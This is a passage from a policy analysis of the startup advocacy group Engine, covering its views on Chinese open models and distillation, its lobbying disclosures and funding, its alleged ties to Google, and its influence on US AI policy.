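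In its July post, Engine accepted that the national security concerns about Chinese models "have merit" and wrote that export controls, sanctions and import restrictions "could be valid tools to use". It asked for a predictable and accountable process, as transparent as the sensitive information allowed, with results "proportionate to the risk or concern". It also said that action against theft should rest on "widely-accepted evidence".

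This is consistent with neutrality between open and closed models, because a sanction on Moonshot would depend on the company's nationality and conduct. It is harder to reconcile with Engine's request that rules be tailored to use, since an import restriction would stop even a harmless startup from using K3. Engine didn't explain how much evidence would be enough, or whether K3 justified a restriction. Engine has become more cautious since 2024, when it rejected restrictions on American open models outright, although it was then defending domestic developers.

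### Distillation and open release

Kratsios's accusation concerned distillation, which means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". Engine's *AI Essentials* post from August 2026 gives the example of a teacher predicting the next word in a sentence, with a 50% chance of "flower", 40% of "tree" and 10% of "house". A student that matches all three probabilities learns more than one that sees only the word "flower", because it also learns that "tree" was nearly as good and "house" much worse. After millions of examples, the student can do many of the teacher's tasks at a much lower cost.

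Engine opposed a blanket ban on distillation, which large developers use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models and startups use to build specialised ones. It objected to covert, coordinated copying of a competitor's model on an industrial scale, and suggested legislation to let AI laboratories share information about suspected copying and respond together.

Engine also wanted to keep this dispute separate from the one over open models: "Distillation is a model training technique, whereas open source is a distribution method." The distinction is sound, because a company can copy a rival's model and keep the result private, or train a model without copying and publish it. A ban on open models would miss the first company and punish the second. But publication makes illicit copying harder to remedy, because a court can't recall the published copies.

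Later events suggest that developers can slow copying without a ban on open models. In October Anthropic reported that new defences had cut the reasoning text that copiers could extract from its models by 90% to 99%, though it acknowledged that the defences might also disrupt legitimate users (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). In November another Chinese developer, Z.ai, fell behind schedule on its next flagship model, partly because of better defences of this kind, according to an unnamed source (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November was also likely to slow Chinese developers by restricting their access to American chips in overseas data centres.

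Zhou reported that by mid-October the government had not banned Chinese open models from the commercial market or put their developers on its trade blacklist over distillation. Congress was considering narrower measures. The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill, would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them, and a provision in the Senate's defence bill would apply to models fine-tuned or distilled from Chinese ones. Under either measure, a startup could still sell a product based on K3 to private customers but might lose the government as a buyer.

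## How has Engine lobbied, who funds it, and what can be traced to it?

Engine has expressed most of its views on AI in comments to federal agencies, and American law doesn't generally count those as lobbying. The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires organisations to register and file quarterly reports only if their staff or hired firms do enough work that the Act counts as lobbying.

That work centres on the "lobbying contact", an oral, written or electronic message to a covered official on a client's behalf. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, employees of the Executive Office of the President and political appointees in agencies, but not most career civil servants, according to the *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) of the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House. An employee counts as a lobbyist after making more than one contact and spending at least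 20% of their time for the employer on lobbying over any three months. The employer must then register if it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. The threshold was $14,000 until 2025, according to Inside Political Law's *LDA's Registration Thresholds Increase for Lobbyist Employers and Lobbying Firms* (2025).

The Act also excludes some messages to covered officials. According to the U.S. Senate's *Definitions*, a statement for the record of a congressional hearing is not a lobbying contact, and neither is a reply to a Federal Register notice requesting public comments if it goes to the official named in the notice. Engine's comments to the NTIA and the OSTP therefore needn't appear in any lobbying report. But if Engine later used the same material in a meeting with a senator's staff, the hours spent writing it could count towards the 20%.

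An organisation of Engine's size can do a fair amount of lobbying before it has to register. In 2024 Engine Advocacy paid Lindfors, its policy director, $125,817, or about $31,500 a quarter. If he had spent a fifth of his time lobbying and nobody else had lobbied, his pay for that work would have been about $6,300 a quarter, less than half the $14,000 limit then in force. He could have spent more than 40% of his time lobbying before his pay alone reached the limit. But if Tummarello and senior policy adviser Jennifer Weinhart had also spent a fifth of their time for Engine Advocacy on lobbying, the total would have been about $16,200, enough to require registration. Lobbying on every issue counts towards the limit, and Engine works on many. Engine says its recent filings cover visas, merger paperwork and independent contractors, among other things.

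### The registered lobbying

Franklin Square Group, a Washington lobbying firm, represented Engine from 2013 through 2018. It earned $30,000 a quarter, or about $720,000 in total, according to ProPublica. The firm's reports from late 2014 onward cover patents, privacy, high-skilled immigration, net neutrality, the taxation of stock options and drones, but none mentions AI. In 2018 the firm added the Export Control Reform Act. Eight years later, export controls took two of Anthropic's models offline.

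A second firm, TwinLogic Strategies, registered to represent Engine Advocacy, effective January 2015. It planned to lobby on science education, diversity in tech hiring and "issues facing startups". Its third-quarter 2017 report in the U.S. Senate (2017) database lists workforce diversity, science education and veterans' education. ProPublica's *Lobbying Relationship* page shows 13 quarterly reports followed by a termination. If TwinLogic filed every quarter, it stopped around the second quarter of 2018.

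ProPublica also lists an engagement with three lobbyists who had worked for Republicans in Congress. Their firm was probably the S-3 Group, which filed a report for Engine Advocacy in early 2016. The bills in the report included the Innovation Act, which dealt with patent litigation.

Web searches found no lobbying report for Engine from 2023 or later, on AI or any other subject. The searches may have missed filings in the official database, and Engine may have lobbied without reaching the reporting thresholds.

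### Founders, meetings and letters

Engine's other main method is to bring founders to meet politicians. In May 2023 it brought eight founders from four states to Washington to ask for a federal privacy law. They spoke on a panel and met their members of Congress, committee staff and aides to the leaders of both chambers. Engine prepared for the visit with research on the cost of state privacy laws and a letter from more than 60 startups.

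Every August, Engine runs Congressional Startup Day, when members of Congress meet startups from their districts or states. Engine reported arranging 18 such meetings in 2023. It also helps founders write op-eds and statements for hearings, and holds policy seminars for them. In May 2023, it launched a video game on Capitol Hill, *Moderator Mayhem*, in which the player works as a content moderator at a startup.

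Little of this was about AI. Engine Advocacy's 2024 tax return, which the nonprofit data site Siviq reproduces, lists "consistent obligations around user privacy and artificial intelligence" among the group's causes. But it lists the subjects of meetings between startups and members of Congress as raising capital, talent and broadband. Founders may well have brought up AI too. Still, Engine's work on AI looks much more like writing to officials than like the campaign it ran on privacy.

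The best evidence that Engine approached Congress about AI is the joint letter it sent to congressional leaders in June 2023. Judging by its file name, the letter asked them to hear from small AI businesses. Such a letter is probably a lobbying contact, since it goes to covered officials without a formal request. However, one letter is unlikely to have taken up a fifth of anyone's working time that quarter.

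Engine was not among the 25 organisations that first signed the July 2026 statement in favour of open weights, which included Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. The statement later gathered more than 200 signatories, and Engine may be one of them. Its initial absence is a little surprising because the statement makes several of the same arguments as Engine, including that open weights let startups build on advanced models without training one, and that governments shouldn't confuse ordinary distillation with theft.

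### Where the money comes from

Engine Advocacy took in $812,360 in 2024, including $810,000 in contributions, which were down about 41% from the year before. It spent $974,984, including a $374,468 grant to Engine Foundation for general support. The deficit left Engine Advocacy with just under $1 million in net assets.

The Foundation had revenue of $461,755 in 2024, according to Siviq, so the grant probably supplied about four-fifths of it. Excluding the grant, the two organisations together raised roughly $900,000 and spent about $1.05 million. These totals are approximate because the two seem to use different accounting methods. Since the advocacy group supports the charity that produces the research, the advocacy group's funders also pay for much of that research.

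The public copy of the tax return withholds donors' names. The total is exactly $810,000, which suggests a small number of large, round gifts rather than many small ones, though this is a guess. Engine says on its website that its money comes from "a wide range of technology companies", many of them former startups, and from philanthropic organisations.

Engine has three identifiable outside funders. Cause IQ's *Engine Foundation* lists a $120,000 grant from the Ewing Marion Kauffman Foundation for work on the barriers facing founders from underrepresented groups, and $10,000 from the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group. The third is Google, which includes Engine Advocacy in a list of the organisations that receive the "most substantial contributions" from its American public policy team (Google, 2025). The list gives no amounts. It also includes hundreds of other names, among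 them the American Civil Liberties Union, the Cato Institute and a Chicago football event, so we can't infer from it how much influence Google has over a group.

Engine Advocacy answered "no" to a question about lobbying on its tax return, but this does not show that it did no lobbying, because it is a 501(c)(4) and only 501(c)(3) charities have to answer that question. A "no" from the Foundation means more, but the one it gave for 2022 covers the year before Engine's main work on AI policy began. Even a later "no" would not rule out comments to agencies, because the tax rules for charities define lobbying as attempts to influence legislation.

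### Did Google create Engine?

The Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group, made the most serious accusation against Engine on 30 May 2018. Its press release, *CfA Releases Report Showing “Startup” Lobbying Group Engine Deeply Tied to Google* (2018), called Engine an apparent "AstroTurf" group, meaning a corporate campaign posing as a grassroots one. The report, *The Lobbyist in the Garage*, argued that Derek Slater, a Google policy manager, had set Engine up and that Engine had served Google's interests ever since.

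Its best evidence is an email from November 2011, in which a Bay Area writer told an engineer that Slater was "starting to pursue" a new advocacy organisation called Engine Advocacy. The email included an invitation to a launch party that Google sponsored, with a Google address for replies. Two of Engine's three founders had worked at Google. Engine shared an office with Hattery, a startup incubator those two had founded, and Hattery paid the third founder's salary. Google bought Hattery in 2013 and hired most of its staff. Franklin Square's lobbying reports support the link because they list the client as "Engine (formerly known as Hattery)".

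Some of the other evidence is much weaker. The Campaign noted that several Google policy staff were among Engine's first Twitter followers, which shows only that they had heard of Engine early. The Campaign also found that Google had disclosed funding Engine every year since 2013, but it couldn't say how much.

The Campaign then compared the two organisations' positions. Engine had sided with Google on online piracy, patents, net neutrality and a bill to make websites liable for sex trafficking, and had kept quiet about Google's market power and acquisitions. The silence is stronger evidence of Google's influence than the agreement, because startups and Google often wanted the same thing for their own reasons. A small website, for example, also has reason to fear liability for what its users post. Startups and Google differ most over competition, so one would expect a group for startups to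 speak about it.

In 2023 Engine filed comments with federal agencies opposing changes that would make acquisitions slower and more expensive. Its position would suit Google, which buys startups, but also many founders and investors, who make their money when a larger company buys them out, so it's unclear from the comments whose interests Engine was representing.

On its website, Engine doesn't respond directly to the report, but it says it "operates independent of its funders" and takes its direction from conversations with startups. The Campaign had interested backers too. Oracle, which was fighting Google in court over copyright, acknowledged in 2016 that it helped fund the Campaign's Google Transparency Project. That is a reason to check the Campaign's evidence carefully, but the 2011 email is still awkward for Engine.

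The email and the launch party make it likely that Google staff helped start Engine, but it is much less certain that Google still directs it. Two of Engine Advocacy's five directors in 2024, Josh Mendelsohn and Derek Parham, were former Google employees, but Mendelsohn left the company in 2009.

### Engine and its funders on AI

Engine and Google both opposed AI licensing, though Engine argued that it would protect companies like Google. In the same 2023 consultation in which Engine warned of a regulatory moat, Google told the NTIA that it preferred existing regulators, with help from NIST, to a new "Department of AI". Engine's argument therefore didn't conflict with the position of its best-known funder, and is weak evidence that Engine is independent of Google. On copyright, Engine's view that developers shouldn't need a licence for all their training data also plainly suits Google.

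Google and Engine were further apart on open models. Google's 2024 comments to the NTIA praised open models for lowering barriers to entry but asked for "a rigorous and holistic assessment" of their benefits and risks, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*. Engine wanted no special rules for them. The two positions differ in emphasis, since an assessment could still end with no special rules. But Google makes its money mainly from closed models, and Engine was defending free alternatives to them.

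Andreessen Horowitz took the position closest to Engine's, telling the NTIA to be wary of calls to treat open models differently from closed ones. Engine had cited the firm's figures on computing costs, but there is no sign that the firm funds it. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, with which Engine published research in 2023, made similar points about cost and security. Engine's views on AI look like those of the large part of the technology industry that wanted light regulation. Google's money may help Engine afford to state those views, but there is no good example of Google changing them.

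The best test of Engine's independence would be its position on an AI rule that helped startups at Google's expense, such as one that required large developers to give smaller companies access to their models on fair terms. The funders Engine depends on would probably dislike such a rule, but many of the startups it speaks for might strongly support it.

### How much difference has Engine made?

The United States still doesn't license AI developers, which is the outcome Engine wanted, but it is hard to give Engine much credit for it. IBM, the White House and eventually OpenAI all opposed licensing or the kind of agency that would run it, and any one of them probably had more influence than the sentence about regulatory moats in Engine's comments to the NTIA.

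Engine also accounted for only a small share of the lobbying on AI. More than 3,500 lobbyists reported working on AI in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*. Engine's six staff spread their time over nine policy areas.

The NTIA's July 2024 report on open models is a better case for Engine's influence. It advised the government not to restrict open weights for now, and to monitor the risks so that it could act later if the evidence justified it. That is close to what Engine had asked for in March, but the NTIA did not rule out special restrictions, which Engine had opposed in principle.

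However, the NTIA's report would very likely have reached the same conclusions if Engine had filed nothing. The NTIA received 362 comments, and much of the industry wanted the same result as Engine. The Open Source Initiative summarised about thirty of the comments, including those from Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and the US Chamber of Commerce, but not Engine's. The report's reliance on marginal risk also seems to have come from someone other than Engine. Researchers at Stanford and Princeton had urged the NTIA to base its policy on that idea, and Engine's comments contain at most a rough version of it.

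The NTIA didn't adopt Engine's preference for purely voluntary audits, and Congress hasn't passed the uniform national rules Engine wants. Public Citizen notes that Senator Ted Cruz failed to get a provision limiting state AI laws through Congress in 2025, and that an executive order on a national policy framework followed that December. An executive order can't override state laws the way an act of Congress can, so startups still face different rules in different states.

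If Engine has had an effect of its own, it is more likely on small measures that few other groups care about. Sponsors of a bill like the Small AI Innovators Empowerment Act, which Engine endorsed in March 2026, would value a startup group's support and have fewer groups competing for their attention. The endorsement doesn't show that Engine helped write the bill or won it any votes, but a sponsor's office could say whether it did.
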